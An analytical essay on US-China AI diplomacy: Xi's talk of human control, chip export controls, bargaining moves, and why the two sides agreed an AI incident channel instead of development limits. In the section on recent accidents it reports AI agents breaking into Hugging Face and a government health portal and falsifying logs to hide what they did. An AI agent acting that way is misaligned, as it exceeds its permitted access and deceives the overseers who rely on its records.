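Xi has said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control. At the September summit, he told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). China has also been building a wider coalition, and at a conference in Shanghai in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, Asia Times reports. AI governance centred on the United Nations would give China many potential allies and make it harder for the United States to set the terms.

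Xi may well fear losing control of AI, but his statements are poor evidence of how much. A trailing country that expects to lose a race would want an agreement that binds both sides equally, even without that fear. China also risks little by calling for safeguards while Washington opposes binding ones. Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting contains no Chinese proposal to limit how capable AI systems become.

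China objects most strongly to American export controls. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips, which they had been renting over the internet from data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rules, Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that it is very important for China to stop the controls from escalating.

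Chinese state media and commentators, however, say that more controls won't hold back Chinese companies. They claim that Washington asked for the September talks because it was afraid of losing the race. It would help China in a negotiation if the Americans believed the controls were both unfair and useless. If the controls did no harm, though, China would have less reason to object to them.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. This suggests that China expects to do better without an agreement than its present position would imply. Bessent, by contrast, thinks China's own chip industry is probably many years behind. If each government believes its own side's optimistic account, this mutual optimism may mean that there is no limit on AI that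 both would prefer to a race.

### Statements as bargaining moves

A president who privately wanted a limit on AI would still have good reason to say he would never slow down, since this might bring a better offer. A Chinese leader desperate for chips would have the same reason to say China could manage without them. So Trump's refusal to slow down could be either a final or a tactical no, in Sebenius's terms, and it is as hard to tell which as it was with Dulles in the 1950s.

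Governments' actions are somewhat better evidence of what they value than their statements, at least when those actions involve some sacrifice. The United States gave up sales when it tightened its chip rules just before a summit, and it risked retaliation, including restrictions on Chinese minerals that its industries need. This suggests that it values its lead in computing power, although it may also have wanted something to trade away later.

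China has also made a sacrifice, if Bessent is right. AsiaOne reports that he told an interviewer Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, because China was building up its own chip industry. A government that passes up good chips today probably expects a long competition. But Bessent had his own reasons to play down the value of the chips China can still buy, and Chinese companies may have wanted more of them than their government did.

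Officials within each government also disagree. Bessent said he disagreed with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over chip restrictions, then played down their differences in November. A Chinese negotiator trying to estimate what having no agreement is worth to the United States would have to guess which of them Trump will listen to.

### Why they agreed on a channel and not on limits

An incident channel leaves both countries' AI programmes as they are, and its benefit doesn't depend on which state is ahead, so neither has to judge who will win the race before agreeing to one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that one country's AI agents accidentally break into the other's critical infrastructure. Without a channel, the victim mistakes the accident for an attack 30 per cent of the time and retaliates, and each state loses 20 units.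 If a channel cuts that 30 per cent to 10, it reduces each state's average loss by 0.4 units a year. Even if running it uses up 0.1 units a year for each state, both gain 0.3.

A limit on AI development would affect the United States and China very differently. A leader that is likely to win the race may be worse off accepting equal terms, and it would also have to pay for inspections and worry that the other state might suddenly abandon the limit to race ahead. By contrast, a channel for communicating about AI incidents needs no inspectors, and a state that stops using it gains no lead in the race.

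Recent accidents have made the benefit easier to see. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems in the same way, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking. Chan expects the channel to cover accidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that both countries' leaders should be told quickly of any incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons.

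The channel will work only if the receiving government believes the message. A government that had attacked on purpose could call and claim it was an accident, so the caller would need to offer evidence that a real attacker would be unlikely to give, such as technical records or help in shutting the agents down. Even records shared in good faith could mislead, because agents may falsify logs to hide what they have done, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

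An incident channel also depends on both governments being willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may stay silent because its leaders are angry, or because an honest answer would reveal how its systems work. Triolo thinks such a channel could still be useful when relations are tense, but will last only if the two sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange.

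### How much further they could go

McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still sees some value in the dialogue, which could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

MacCarthy and Schonander propose limiting the talks to an exchange of technical best practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and unreliable AI systems. They would exclude export controls, which would keep the chip dispute out of the talks. But looser controls seem to be the concession China wants most, so such a narrow agenda is unlikely to lead to terms that restrict either side.

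Others hope that small agreements will lead to larger ones. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for future cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests starting with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. Each government could act on what it learned without the other's permission, so such talks could make AI safer even if the two never agreed on a limit.

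The Cold War gives some support to both views. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests the same year. They took another nine years to limit strategic arms. This history shows that rivals can begin with communication and later accept restrictions, although the hotline didn't cause either treaty. By 1972, however, the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, and both sides could count missiles by satellite. In AI, Trump says that China is at least a year behind, and no one has yet shown that inspectors can count its chips.

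McGuire's judgement fits what the two governments have said and done so far, but it applies to their current relationship. A serious accident could make both governments think a catastrophe more likely, and a Chinese breakthrough could make Washington less confident of winning. Either would change how they value having no agreement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026.
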